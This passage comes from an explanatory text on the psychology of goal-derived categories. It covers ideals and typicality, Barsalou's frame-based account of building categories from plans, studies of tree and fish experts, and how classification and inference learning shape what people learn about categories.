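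This appears to contradict Barsalou, but part of the disagreement may come from the question researchers ask. Barsalou measured typicality by how good an example each item was, which was standard practice and is the definition used here. He treated "how good an example" and "how typical" as the same question, an assumption that Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel (2006) tested in *Ideals Aren't Always Typical*.

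Ninety students learned to sort pictures of an octagon overlapping a square into two categories. For some students, the categories depended on whether the octagon was larger or smaller than the square. For the rest, they depended on which shape was darker. The students practised for at least 200 trials and stopped once they had classified twelve pictures in a row correctly. All the practice pictures came from a limited range of sizes and shades.

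Next, the students saw pairs of pictures. Some chose the better example of a category, and others chose the more typical one. In the most informative pairs, both pictures belonged to the category, but one looked like those from practice and the other exaggerated the difference, for example with an octagon that was larger relative to the square than any they had seen. Students choosing the better example strongly preferred the exaggerated picture, while those choosing the more typical one were divided almost evenly. Most students in this second group consistently chose one kind of picture.

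The two questions made no such difference when only one of the pictures belonged to the category. Both groups chose according to the relation between the shapes, even if that meant choosing a picture with extreme sizes over one that looked like those from practice. Kittur and colleagues suggested that people first decide whether something belongs and only then judge how good or typical it is. They also noted that everyone had learned the categories in the same way, so people must have learned both the extreme and the usual values during practice.

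The shapes served no purpose beyond the sorting task, so this experiment does not test how goals affect typicality. But it does show that people can rank the same items differently by "good" and by "typical", which makes Barsalou's disagreement with Kim and Murphy easier to understand. In the table of diet foods, celery could be the best example while an apple is the most typical choice in the everyday sense. Barsalou's conclusion holds up well for which items people call good examples, but Kim and Murphy's evidence counts against extending it to which items people think represent the category.

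The range of items may also matter. Barsalou's students rated things that people encounter, and a real food with fewer calories need not seem strange. An invented item that reaches the ideal could serve the goal better than any real one and still seem unrepresentative. Typicality may therefore rise towards the ideal among known items and fall beyond them. That would fit both sets of findings, but not the students who preferred shapes more extreme than any they had seen.

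Kim and Murphy also asked whether a category has only one ideal. People may want opposite things from a harmful product such as cigarettes, since a smoker may value a strong taste and someone trying to quit may value less nicotine. Ordinary goals can also have more than one ideal. In a fire, one family may save the possessions that would cost the most to replace, while another may save those that money can't replace.

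Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms (2023), in *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models*, studied such differences by inferring people's criteria from their choices in ad hoc and goal-derived categories, such as foods to buy on a diet and belongings to save from a burning house. Their statistical model assumes that people choose an item more often the better it meets their criteria. If one group picks jewellery and cash while another picks letters and photographs, the model can separate the groups and estimate how well each item meets each group's criteria. Averaging over everyone could obscure such a split and produce a compromise ideal that nobody has. They found that the model accounted for the differences between people in ten categories.

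### A difference of degree

Ideals are related to typicality in taxonomic categories as well as goal-derived ones. In Experiment 1, the partial correlations were almost the same (.45 for taxonomic categories and .44 for goal-derived ones). Vegetables share many features and so have a clear family resemblance, but people also judge a vegetable to be a better example if it is more nutritious. This is not surprising for vegetables, tools, clothes or vehicles, because people use them. Ideals are less obviously relevant to birds, but birds were the only taxonomic category for which Voorspoels and colleagues clearly found the ideal-dimension model to be best. Since the model does not identify the ideal, this result could mean that typical birds are extreme in "birdiness" rather than useful to anyone. Other researchers have found that tree experts also rate trees by ideals.

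Some goal-derived categories behave like taxonomic ones. The exemplar model best accounted for hunting weapons and things used to bake an apple pie. Hunting weapons are all weapons, so they already resemble one another in ways that matter for hunting. When the features that serve a goal belong to a cluster of correlated features, an item's similarity to other members is a fairly good guide to its usefulness. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the equipment and ingredients for an apple pie differ widely from one another.

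The gap between .71 and .05 for family resemblance is large, and it is still the clearest difference in typicality between the two types. But it concerns how much one influence contributes, and the other influences affect typicality in both types. A category can therefore lie anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much its members' features overlap and how much people judge them by what they are for. Its position can also change when a new name gives people a reason to care about a property they could otherwise ignore, as happened in Barsalou's second experiment.

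## How a plan produces a category

An ideal such as zero calories helps explain how people rank the members of a goal-derived category, but people first have to work out what belongs in it. Barsalou's *Deriving Categories to Achieve Goals* (1991) gives an account of this that starts from planning, and he restates it in his entry on ad hoc categories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Someone planning a holiday has to decide where to go, how to get there and what to take, and each decision needs a set of options. In his account, these sets are the ad hoc categories.

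### From a goal to its members

The process has four steps:

1. The goal activates a frame, a structure in memory with slots for the things an activity involves. The frame for a trip has slots for the location, the transport and the things to pack.
2. The person refines a slot by adding constraints and optimizations. A constraint is a condition that a member must satisfy, such as being reachable by train. An optimization is a property that a member should have as much or as little of as possible, such as the number of stops on the way.
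3. The refined slot now works as a concept and picks out the things that fit it. For someone living in Glasgow, Barsalou suggests, these might be Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris.
4. The person chooses one of them, which fills the slot and limits what can go in the others.

Constraints determine what belongs to the category, and optimizations determine which members are better than others. The end point of an optimization is an ideal, such as a journey with no stops. The same property can play either role. For example, one traveller may need a trip that costs less than £450, while another may want the cheapest trip possible.

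The frame also explains why a person attends to some features and ignores others. Barsalou's example is packing a suitcase. A shirt, a toothbrush and a book come from three different taxonomic categories and differ in most respects, but someone filling the slot for things to pack notices that all three are small, light and essential. In the same way, the slot a family is trying to fill during a fire determines which column they look at in the table of animals.

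According to Barsalou's *Categories at the interface of cognition and action* (2021), the members of such categories also connect a person's thinking to the world. For example, the slot for things to pack is only part of a plan until the traveller fills it with a particular shirt from a particular drawer.

### One trip with two goals

Suppose someone in Glasgow is free from Friday 12 June to Monday 15 June and can spend £450 on travel and accommodation. They think of five places to go. The figures are invented.

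| Place | Hours by train, each way | Return fare | Hotel, three nights | Friends living there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverness | 3 | £60 | £210 | 0 |
| York | 4 | £90 | full | 1 |
| London | 5 | £130 | £300 | 2 |
| Brussels | 9 | £240 | £200 | 4 |
| Paris | 9 | £260 | £290 | 3 |

At first the traveller wants a rest. The constraints are an available hotel room on those dates and a total cost of no more than £450, and the optimization is the shortest possible journey. York fails because its hotels are full, and Paris fails because it would cost £550. Inverness, London and Brussels remain, ranked from shortest journey to longest.

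Now suppose the traveller wants to see old friends and can stay with them. A place must have at least one friend living in it, and the more friends the better. The traveller no longer needs a hotel, so York becomes possible and Paris costs only £260. Inverness is ruled out because no friend lives there.

| Place | Rank when the goal is to rest | Rank when the goal is to see friends |
|---|---|---|
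| Inverness | 1 | – |
| York | – | 4 |
| London | 2 | 3 |
| Brussels | 3 | 1 |
| Paris | – | 2 |

Both plans use the same dates, budget and facts about the five places. But the new goal removes one place from the category, adds two, and reverses the order of London and Brussels, the only places in both categories. The budget excludes Paris from the first plan but not the second because the new goal changes what fills another slot, the place to stay.

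If the traveller picks Brussels, the rest of the plan changes. The things to pack now include a passport, which they wouldn't for London. The traveller has to set off early on Friday to have any time there that day, and has £210 left. Other parts of the plan can also limit the choice of destination. Losing a passport, for example, rules out Brussels and Paris before the traveller has started thinking about where to go.

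### Building a category and learning one

Psychologists have usually held that people learn taxonomic categories from examples. A child sees many birds over several years, notices that feathers, wings and beaks go together, and forms a concept from what the birds have in common. Barsalou argues that in ad hoc categories the concept comes before the examples. The traveller combines ideas already in memory, such as "place", "by train" and "under £450", and uses the combined concept to look for members.

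A category built from a goal can be empty. With a budget of £50, the traveller could afford none of the five places but would still know exactly what to look for. By contrast, a child who has never come across a bird, or heard about one, has nothing from which to learn the category. The two processes also go wrong in different ways. Someone who has only seen penguins may conclude that birds cannot fly, because the examples were unrepresentative. Someone planning a trip is more likely to forget a requirement, such as the need for a passport.

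The two processes still depend on each other. The traveller can build the category of possible destinations only because they have learned what trips involve and what Brussels is like. Goals also influence learning from examples. In *Goal Constraint in Category Learning*, participants interacted with unfamiliar items in ways that gave them different goals, and they came to organise their knowledge of the items around the features relevant to their goal. So the two processes differ most clearly in where they start.

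### How a category becomes permanent and gets a word

Someone who travels every week does not need to work out what to pack each time. Barsalou proposes that a category becomes well established in memory when people use it regularly, and that it then supports habits and expertise. His unpublished week-long study with Ross fits this proposal. A category established this way is still goal-derived but no longer ad hoc.

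Before such a category has its own word, people describe it with a phrase. Linguists have identified expressions that often indicate an ad hoc category, including vague nouns such as "things", lists of examples, and endings such as "and stuff" or "or whatever". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can now use these expressions to find ad hoc categories in texts automatically. This could help show which categories people make in daily life. The expressions don't always indicate an ad hoc category, however, since "apples, pears and stuff" may just mean fruit.

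A category that is important enough in a culture may get its own word. One of Barsalou's examples is "food", which is goal-derived even though it seems as ordinary a category as "bird". Its members include plants, animals and manufactured things, such as apples, salmon and bread. A salmon has far more in common with an inedible fish than with a loaf of bread, but salmon and bread are both foods because they can fill the same slot in the frame for eating. The constraint on that slot is that a thing must be edible, and the optimizations include nutrition and taste. Barsalou adds that the category differs somewhat from person to person, depending on their eating habits.

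"Food" fits the account well, though not perfectly. Rosch and colleagues had left it out of their experiments because it cuts across so many other categories. But people have bred apples to be sweeter and baked bread to be easier to eat, so many foods now share features because people wanted to eat them. In this way, people can create new clusters of features to suit a category that originally cut across existing ones.

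"Payment" is a clearer example. Barsalou lists it with "buyer", "seller" and "merchandise" as words for slots in the frame for buying. A coin looks more like a medal than like a bank transfer, but coins and bank transfers can both be payments. An object's features are not enough to make it a payment. A banknote in a drawer becomes one only when someone hands it over in exchange for something, and if a collector buys a rare banknote, that note is the merchandise. "Payment" depends on the frame more completely than "food" does, because an apple is edible whether or not anyone is planning a meal.

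Neither example shows how a person acquires the category. A child can learn the word "food" by hearing adults apply it to apples and bread, without ever having planned a meal. Once a category has a name, people can learn it from examples, as they do other categories, even if it first arose because of a goal. Barsalou's examples are good evidence that ordinary vocabulary includes goal-derived categories, but they do not show that people originally built each one for a particular occasion.

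### Training people to build categories

If people solve practical problems by building goal-derived categories, practice at building them should improve problem solving. Chrysikou (2006), in *When shoes become hammers*, tested this prediction with insight problems, which are usually hard because people start with the wrong idea of what they are looking at. In the Candle Problem, for example, people must attach a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and a few other items. They tend to see the box only as a container. One solution is to tack the empty box to the wall and stand the candle on it, which requires seeing the box as a member of the category "things that could hold a candle against a wall".

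The first of her two experiments had 140 participants. Chrysikou (2005), in *Goal-Derived Categorization as Predictor of Problem-Solving Performance*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. She randomly assigned undergraduates to four groups of 35:

| Group | Task before the problems |
|---|---|
| Category training | Putting items into goal-derived categories as well as their usual ones |
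| Category training with critical items | The same task, with a set of "critical" items included |
| First comparison group | A test of finding simple shapes hidden in complex ones |
| Second comparison group | Word association |

Everyone then attempted the same seven problems, including the Candle Problem, two coin puzzles and a problem with two strings. The groups with category training did notably better than the comparison groups. Chrysikou also checked whether gender or general ability, measured by scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, could explain the result. Gender, SAT scores and the type of task done beforehand together accounted for 29% of the variation in performance. Her statistics imply that the type of task contributed about 19 of those 29 percentage points.

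In the second experiment, Chrysikou did not tell the 80 participants that the training was relevant to the problems, and it still helped. This makes it less likely that participants did better simply because they took the training as a hint about how to solve the problems, although some may have seen the connection for themselves.

It is harder to tell whether the training worked by improving categorisation. Thinking of new categories for a shoe also means thinking of unusual uses for it, which neither comparison task required. The training might therefore have made people more flexible thinkers in general. Wen, Butler and Koutstaal (2013), in *Improving insight and non-insight problem solving with brief interventions*, reasoned that if generating alternative uses improves goal-directed thinking, it should also improve broader abilities such as fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar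 problems) and executive functions (the control of attention and action).

Results for individual problems would help separate these explanations. If training mainly helped people find new uses for objects, it should improve performance more on the Candle Problem than on a coin puzzle, where no object needs a new use. A similar improvement on both would suggest a more general effect. Chrysikou's 2005 analysis used overall performance, so it does not show which explanation is right. Her experiments are good evidence that a short exercise can improve problem solving, but weaker evidence that people build categories the way Barsalou describes. They did not test whether people refine a slot with constraints and optimizations before looking for members.

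### What the account leaves open

Barsalou says that researchers still know relatively little about ad hoc categories, including how people construct them spontaneously, how they become established through use and how the brain implements them. He says that computational and neural models of these processes would be significant contributions. He has suggested that frames could work through simulation, in which people think about something by partly re-creating the experience of perceiving or using it. A traveller might imagine fitting a coat into a suitcase. This suggests what a frame might be made of, but a working model would also have to specify how a person gets from a goal to a ranked set of members.

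One difficulty is explaining where the constraints and candidates come from. The worked example began with a budget and five places, but a real traveller has to realise that cost matters and think of York. Barsalou's earlier suggestion that people search familiar categories and test what they find explains part of this, but not which categories they search or when they stop.

Typicality must also have a source other than optimizations, because a category such as "things that can float" has a graded structure but no obvious optimization.

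Finally, people often have more than one optimization and have to trade them off. Suppose the traveller wants to see as many friends as possible and also wants a short journey. A simple way to combine the two is

score = number of friends − w × hours of travel each way

where w is how many friends the traveller would give up seeing to save an hour. If w is 0.25, Brussels scores 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 and London scores 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, so Brussels is better. If w is 0.75, Brussels scores −2.75 and London scores −1.75, so London is better. Above 1, York overtakes them both. The frame, the constraints and the two optimizations are the same each time, so a model that predicts which city the traveller will prefer also has to explain what determines w.

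## Groups who use the same things for different purposes

A traveller's goal changes from trip to trip, but a landscaper may spend a whole career choosing trees that suit people's gardens, and a park worker may spend just as long clearing up after trees that drop their branches. If goals shape concepts, these two people should come to group the same trees differently. Experimenters can't assign people to careers for decades, so comparing existing groups is the closest they can get to a natural test.

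Groups that use the same things for different purposes rarely differ only in their goals. They may also differ in exposure (which things they come across and how often) and in knowledge (what they have learned about those things from experience, schooling or the people around them). Any of these differences could explain why two groups sort trees differently.

### Three kinds of tree expert

Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997), in *Categorization and Reasoning Among Tree Experts*, compared taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers from the Chicago area. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, describe what each group does. The taxonomists work in research, consulting and education. The landscapers look for trees that suit a particular setting, preferably ones that resist disease and need little care. The maintenance workers plant,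 prune and treat trees in parks and along streets, and remove damaged ones. All the participants had worked with trees for at least ten years.

Twenty-four experts sorted cards naming 48 local tree species. The researchers asked them to "put together the trees that go together by nature" in as many groups as they liked, then to merge these into larger groups, and finally to split the original groups into smaller ones. Each person's sorting produced a hierarchy, in which the distance between two species depends on how many levels up one must go to find a group containing both. If someone puts white oak and bur oak in one group and only later merges the oaks with the maples, white oak is closer to bur oak than to sugar maple.

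Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) later summarised the results in *Tall is typical*. The experts broadly agreed about which trees were similar, and most of their groups followed biological kinds or the trees' form. The taxonomists made no groups based on use, and their sorts correlated at .97 with the scientific classification. The landscapers made the most groups based on use, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main group of this type was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood, make a mess and spring up where nobody wants them. Otherwise their sorts, like the taxonomists', were closer to the scientific classification than the landscapers' were.

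The phrase "by nature" may have encouraged people to sort by biological kind, in which case the study understates the influence of goals. The researchers used the phrase because people they asked to sort by similarity in other studies typically replied "similar in what respects?" and then disagreed widely.

In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues suggest that how closely a group's categories match the scientific classification depends on how the group's goals relate to that classification. This may explain why the landscapers differed from science more than the maintenance workers did. Shade trees come from many biological families, so a landscaper's goals lead to different groupings from the scientific ones. A birdwatcher's goal is to identify birds, which requires much the same distinctions as science, and expert birdwatchers do sort birds more scientifically than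 novices. But Boster and Johnson (1989) found that commercial fishermen sorted ocean fish less scientifically than novices did. The suggestion fits all these cases, though it was made after most of the findings.

### Sorting by use and reasoning by kind

A category can affect how people sort things without affecting what they infer about them. According to Lynch and colleagues, the 1997 study found that maintenance workers relied on the same organisation when sorting trees and when reasoning about new properties of trees. Landscapers sorted trees partly by use, but relied on scientifically relevant dimensions when reasoning about new properties.

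The finding shows that landscapers had more than one way of grouping trees and could set aside their goal-derived categories when these were irrelevant. It does not show that those categories had no effect on their reasoning, though it is sometimes taken to. Most of the experts' groups were biological to begin with, so the results of the two tasks differed only in degree. The type of property also matters. Two trees that suit a narrow street may be unrelated, so a new biological property found in one is weak evidence about the other. A landscaper who wanted to know which trees would survive the salt that Chicago spreads on its roads would have much more reason to think about street trees.

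Coley and colleagues gave the three types of expert another kind of reasoning problem. One new disease affects eastern white pine and weeping willow, and another affects white birch and river birch. Which is likely to affect more other kinds of tree? On a model by Osherson and colleagues (1990), the answer depends on how well each pair covers the whole category. Suppose there are only six species, in three related pairs: pine and spruce, willow and poplar, and the two birches. Let similarity be 1 between a species and itself, 0.8 within a related pair and 0.2 otherwise. Coverage is then the average similarity of each species to whichever of the diseased trees it most resembles:

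- Pine and willow: (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 6 ≈ 0.67
- The two birches: (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 6 ≈ 0.47

The model therefore predicts that people will choose the more diverse pair. Taxonomists chose it in 86% of cases and landscapers in 71%, but maintenance workers chose it in only 27%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the maintenance workers thought the birches' disease would spread further, often reasoning that birches catch diseases easily and that people plant them everywhere. This is a good argument, and Coley and colleagues stress that the problems have no obviously correct answer.

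The maintenance workers' experience clearly influenced their inferences, but they relied on what they knew about how diseases spread rather than on a category such as weed trees. Many landscapers also mentioned how common or vulnerable a tree was, so they did not reason purely from biological kinship either.

Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, gave the same three types of expert three reasoning tasks, one of which asked about "all trees" instead of "more other kinds of trees". Overall, the experts did not favour the more diverse pair. The early percentages for the separate groups are therefore less certain than the finding that experts often reason from causes.

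### What makes a good example of a tree

Lynch and colleagues then asked whether experience changes which trees people consider good examples. They had 24 experts (5 taxonomists, 9 landscapers and 10 maintenance workers) and 20 undergraduates rate the 48 species, using the same instructions as Rosch and Mervis. They compared the ratings with each tree's family resemblance, familiarity, usual height, frequency along local streets, and weediness, measured by how often experts had put the tree in a group of weed trees.

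Familiarity was the only predictor for the students (a partial correlation of .88). For the experts, the best predictor was weediness (−.59, or about 35% of the variation that the other measures left unexplained), followed by height (.54, 29%) and family resemblance (.35, 12%). Studies of birds and furniture had led psychologists to expect family resemblance to be the best predictor in a taxonomic category.

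The ratings of individual species show the difference. The students ranked the Amur maple first, though few of them had heard of it, presumably because they knew other maples. The experts ranked it 46th, and it usually grows to only about 17 feet. The eastern cottonwood was the tallest species in the study at 88 feet, but experts often classed it as a weed tree and ranked it 29th.

A tree is a weed only if it causes trouble for someone, so weediness depends on human purposes. Lynch and colleagues mention that ecologists, who were not in the study, call imported trees weeds when they invade natural habitats. Local ecologists also count the sugar maple as a weed because it shades out young oaks, but the experts in the study ranked it second of the 48 trees.

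It is less clear that height serves a goal. Tall trees give more shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade as a concern. Lynch and colleagues think height may matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs and other plants. If so, one of the two main ideals among experts has little to do with their work.

The three groups of experts also differed from one another:

| Partial correlation with ratings | Maintenance workers | Landscapers | Taxonomists |
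|---|---|---|---|
| Height | .26 | .57 | .60 |
| Weediness | −.55 | −.45 | −.50 |

Height did not reliably predict the ratings of the maintenance workers, who also gave some weight to family resemblance. The taxonomists' ratings are harder to explain by goals. Taxonomists don't have to clean up after weedy trees, and none of them had made a group of weed trees when sorting, yet they lowered their ratings of these trees as much as the landscapers did. They may have picked up this attitude from other people who work with trees, which would be an effect of knowledge. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five taxonomists.

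Lynch and colleagues asked people how good an example each tree was but, as Kittur and colleagues point out, did not test whether people would answer the same way if asked how typical it was. The results are therefore safest as evidence about which trees people consider good examples. Other studies found similar effects of experience. Burnett and colleagues (2005) found that expert fishermen considered desirable fish the best examples of freshwater fish. Atran (1999) asked Itza' Maya people in Guatemala which birds were the "true" ones, and they chose the turkey, explaining that the wild turkey is beautiful and tastes good. American students chose small perching birds, which have the highest family resemblance.

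### Two groups with the same goal

If differences between experts come from their goals, people with the same goals and equal experience should agree more as they learn more. Medin and colleagues tested this in north central Wisconsin, where the Menominee, a Native American people, have their reservation. The participants were 16 Menominee fishermen and 16 "majority-culture" fishermen of European descent from nearby. The Menominee had fished for an average of 44 years and the others for 37.5. Both groups fished rivers and lakes in every season, used much the same methods, and mostly fished for the same species.

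The two groups had similar goals, but the Menominee cared more about food and the majority-culture fishermen more about sport. The majority-culture fishermen often released bass that a Menominee fisherman would have eaten, and they took more interest in the muskie, the largest game fish in the area.

The researchers used the same sorting task as for the trees, with 44 kinds of fish. They correlated the distances between fish in each person's sort with those in everyone else's, and looked for a common pattern behind the correlations. Each person gets a score for how closely they follow this pattern, and the product of two people's scores is the expected correlation between their sorts. The average score was .82 for the majority-culture experts and .68 for the Menominee. The sorts of two Menominee fishermen with average scores should correlate at .68 × .68 ≈ .46. If they correlate at .55, the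 extra .09 means the two men share something that the common pattern doesn't include.

A single pattern accounted for 57% of the variation across all 32 people, and everyone followed it to some extent. But the Menominee also agreed with one another more than it predicted, which the majority-culture experts did not. The reasons people gave for their groups suggest what the Menominee shared:

| Reason for a group | Majority culture | Menominee |
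|---|---|---|
| Kind or form, such as "bass family" | 62% | 33% |
| Use or value, such as "game fish" | 32% | 27% |
| Ecology, such as "river fish" | 6% | 40% |

Some of the differences match the groups' goals. Twelve majority-culture fishermen had a group of undesirable or "garbage" fish, compared with five Menominee, and only the majority-culture fishermen put suckers in it. Only the Menominee described largemouth and smallmouth bass as food. But the two groups gave reasons based on use about equally often, and differed most in how often they gave ecological reasons. Preferring food to sport doesn't easily explain why a person would think so much more about whether a fish lives in a river or a lake.

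The difference in ecology doesn't seem to come from knowledge either. Medin and colleagues also asked about relations between species and had people sort the fish by habitat. They concluded that the two groups knew much the same things but differed in how they organised this knowledge and how easily it came to mind. They suggested that a community can pass on habits of thought that make some facts more noticeable than others, such as the assumption that every fish has a role to play.

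The Menominee community places great value on living sustainably with nature and taking only what one needs. The majority-culture fishermen also protected fish, and their clubs raised money to stock lakes and rivers and encouraged people to release what they caught. In *Why Folkbiology Matters* (2006), Medin, Ross and colleagues report that the two groups share knowledge, values and attitudes about fishing practices but organise them around different ethical principles. One could describe the Menominee emphasis on sustainability as a broader goal, but if every such principle counts as a goal, it becomes hard to say what evidence could count against an effect of goals.

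People can also form nearly the same categories for different reasons. Medin and colleagues give the extreme example of the wood tick, which distinguishes mammals from other things quite accurately by detecting butyric acid. Similarly, two groups of people can sort cards into similar piles while thinking differently about the things on the cards.

### One food in two systems

Most people group food in more than one way, as the landscapers did with trees. Yoghurt, for example, is both a dairy product and a breakfast food. Psychologists use the term cross-classification for holding one item in several category systems at once. The dairy category is based on what a food is made from, while the breakfast category is based on when people eat it and includes eggs, cereal and orange juice.

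In seven studies, Ross and Murphy (1999), in *Food for thought*, had people name categories of food, rate how well foods belonged to them and sort foods into groups. People classified foods both by kind, such as meats, and by occasion, such as dinner foods. Which system they used to make an inference depended on the question. They relied on the kind of food to infer what it contains, and on the occasion to infer when or how others eat it. For example, someone who learns that steak is high in iron may expect the same of other meats, but someone who learns that people often drink wine with steak may expect the same of other dinner foods.

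In a companion paper, *Induction with cross-classified categories*, Murphy and Ross (1999) asked whether people ever use two categories to make a single prediction, such as when they think of a bagel as both a bread and a breakfast food. Across six experiments, they found some evidence that people do, although other research suggests that people tend to use only the category that seems most relevant.

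Cross-classification does not require expertise. Nguyen and Murphy's *An Apple is More Than Just a Fruit* (2003) found that four-year-olds could place the same food in two categories, one based on kind and one based on occasion. Three-year-olds used both types of category, but the study did not show that they could apply both to the same food.

These studies have an advantage over comparisons between professions, because differences in knowledge or exposure can't explain why the same people switch between categories. A person knows just as much about steak when asked about iron as when asked about wine. However, the experiments show only that people's purposes affect which of their existing categories they use, not how they acquired those categories.

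### Goals, exposure and knowledge

The comparisons in these studies leave different explanations open:

| Comparison | Goals | Exposure | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree experts and students | Differ | Differs | Differs |
| Types of tree expert | Differ | Differs somewhat | Differs |
| Menominee and majority-culture fishermen | Mostly the same | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |
| One person answering two questions about food | Differ | The same | The same |

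The students had seen plenty of trees, so being around trees is not enough to produce an expert's ideals. But the experts had more contact with trees, knew more about them and had practical reasons to care, and the study cannot show which of these mattered most. The types of tree expert had comparable experience but had learned different things at work. The landscapers and taxonomists had also generally spent longer in education than the maintenance workers, which might explain why they chose the more diverse pair of trees more often.

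Adding a third group can sometimes rule out an explanation. On problems about diseases in mammals, Michigan students chose the more diverse pair in 96% of cases and Itza' Maya participants in only 35%. Medin and Atran point out in *The Native Mind* that the groups differ in age, education, literacy, livelihood and language, among other things, and that it is unclear which of these a researcher should treat as part of the culture. With the tree experts included, some Americans chose the diverse pair and others did not, so the difference cannot simply be one between Americans and Maya. The taxonomists knew a great deal about trees and still chose the diverse pair, so extensive knowledge does not always lead people away from it.

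To isolate the effect of goals, researchers would have to start with people who know nothing about a set of items, randomly assign them different goals, and show everyone the same items and facts equally often. They would then test what people remember and how they sort and reason. If two groups remembered the same facts but sorted the items differently, the goal must have affected how they organised their knowledge. If they remembered different facts, the goal may have worked by directing their attention. Another group with no goal could study exactly the facts that one of these groups remembered, to test whether knowledge alone is enough to produce the same categories.

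Researchers can assign learning tasks in the laboratory, but only for hours or days. To study real careers, they could test apprentices before training and again several years later. The first test would show whether future landscapers already sort trees differently from future park workers. Even so, the comparison would not separate the effects of goals from those of knowledge, because a job provides both.

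### How much the groups agreed

The tree experts' ratings were quite similar across professions. The correlation was .81 between landscapers and taxonomists, .76 between maintenance workers and taxonomists, and .75 between maintenance workers and landscapers. Even groups with identical views would correlate below 1, because averages over five or ten people contain some noise. If any two experts' ratings correlate at about .5, as those of Barsalou's students did, groups of these sizes with no real difference between them would correlate at about .87, .87 and .90, respectively. On that assumption, the landscapers and taxonomists agreed almost as closely as groups with identical views would, and the maintenance workers differed modestly from both.

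When people sorted the fish, the common pattern accounted for 57% of the variation. The next largest pattern accounted for about 7.5%, so even if it were entirely a difference between the two communities, it would be only about an eighth as large. The rest consists of smaller patterns and differences between individuals, so purpose or culture should not be given as the explanation for all of the remaining 43%.

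The groups therefore sorted mostly alike, and only a small part of the sorting clearly followed purpose: the landscapers' street and shade trees, the maintenance workers' weeds, and the fishermen's disagreements about bass and suckers. Groups differed more in the reasons they gave and the inferences they drew. Ecological reasons made up 6% of those given in one community of fishermen and 40% in the other, and the share of experts' answers favouring the more diverse pair of trees ranged from 27% to 86%. Purpose may explain part of these larger differences, but they are also where knowledge, schooling and culture are hardest to rule out as explanations.

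## How a learning task changes what is learned

Some landscapers may have chosen their job because of how they already thought about trees, so comparing them with people in other occupations cannot show that the job shaped their ideas. Assigning learning tasks at random avoids this problem. The groups should then be alike on average in everything but the task, so if they learn different things about the same items, the task is the likely cause. The task could still have caused the difference in several ways, because it affects what people look at and which questions they answer as well as what they are trying to achieve.

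### Two ways to learn the same category

Yamauchi and Markman (1998), in *Category Learning by Inference and Classification*, compared people who learned categories by classification, by inference, or by a mixture of both. In classification learning, a person sees an item's features and predicts its category. In inference learning, the person sees the category's name and all the features but one, and predicts the missing feature. The two tasks are logically almost the same, since the name can count as another feature, and both then involve predicting a missing feature from the others. Yet Yamauchi and Markman concluded that the tasks require different strategies, and that people form categories that suit the strategy they used.

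An experiment with drawings of imaginary bugs makes the difference easy to see. Chin-Parker and Ross (2002), in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference*, gave each bug five attributes, each with two possible forms, written here as 1 and 0. Some students learned to tell these two kinds apart:

| Deegers | Lokads |
|---|---|
| 11110 | 00010 |
| 11101 | 00001 |
| 11011 | 00111 |
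| 10111 | 01011 |
| 01111 | 10011 |

The five digits might stand for antennae, legs, tail, body and eyes, though the order varied between students. Each attribute is useful to a different extent in the two tasks:

| | Antennae | Legs | Tail | Body | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deegers with form 1 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Lokads with form 1 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
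| Chance that a bug with form 1 is a Deeger | .8 | .8 | .8 | .5 | .5 |
| Correct inference for a Deeger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct inference for a Lokad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Students classifying bugs could ignore the body and eyes, which looked the same in most Deegers and most Lokads. Any bug with form 1 on at least two of the other three attributes was a Deeger. Students learning by inference had to answer questions about all five attributes. The experimenters removed only features that had the category's usual form, so a student who knew the usual form of every attribute would always be right.

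The antennae, legs and tail are diagnostic, meaning they help tell the categories apart. The typical Deeger body and eyes are not diagnostic, because Lokads share them.

### What each group knew afterwards

In the first experiment, students saw pairs of Deegers and chose the more typical one. In some pairs, both bugs were equally close to the perfect Deeger, 11111, but one had all three diagnostic features (such as 11110) and the other had only two (such as 01111). Students who had learned by classification chose the bug with all three features 79% of the time, while those who had learned by inference chose it 56% of the time, which was not reliably different from guessing.

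Chance no longer fully determined who was in each group, however, because Chin-Parker and Ross replaced students who failed to learn the categories. They replaced eight from the inference group and only two from the classification group, so the remaining inference learners may have been unusually able or patient. In the second experiment the numbers were closer (five and seven), and the results were clearer. Forty-eight students rated bugs from 1, not at all typical, to 7, very typical. These are the average ratings for bugs that had all three diagnostic features:

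| Typical but non-diagnostic features | Classification learners | Inference learners |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.92 | 6.06 |
| One | 5.98 | 5.24 |
| Neither | 5.88 | 4.63 |

The body and eyes made practically no difference to the classification learners' ratings, which fell by about 1.5 points for each missing diagnostic feature. Inference learners lowered their ratings by 1.1 to 1.3 points for a missing diagnostic feature and by 0.6 to 0.9 for a missing non-diagnostic one. Chin-Parker and Ross (2004) later returned to this contrast between the two tasks in *Diagnosticity and prototypicality in category learning*.

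In one of Yamauchi and Markman's experiments, a block of inference learning helped people learn to classify afterward, but classifying first did not help them with inference. This may be because people who know that Deeger bugs are usually 11111 and Lokad bugs 00011 can work out which attributes distinguish them. Knowing only that the first three attributes distinguish the bugs is not enough to work out what a Deeger's eyes usually look like.

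Love, Markman and Yamauchi (2000), in *Modeling Classification and Inference Learning*, found that a computer model called SUSTAIN could reproduce people's performance on both classification and inference tasks by forming different internal representations for each. Other models they tried did less well. Different representations could therefore produce the results, but a model's success can't establish that people have them.

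### How much depends on the label?

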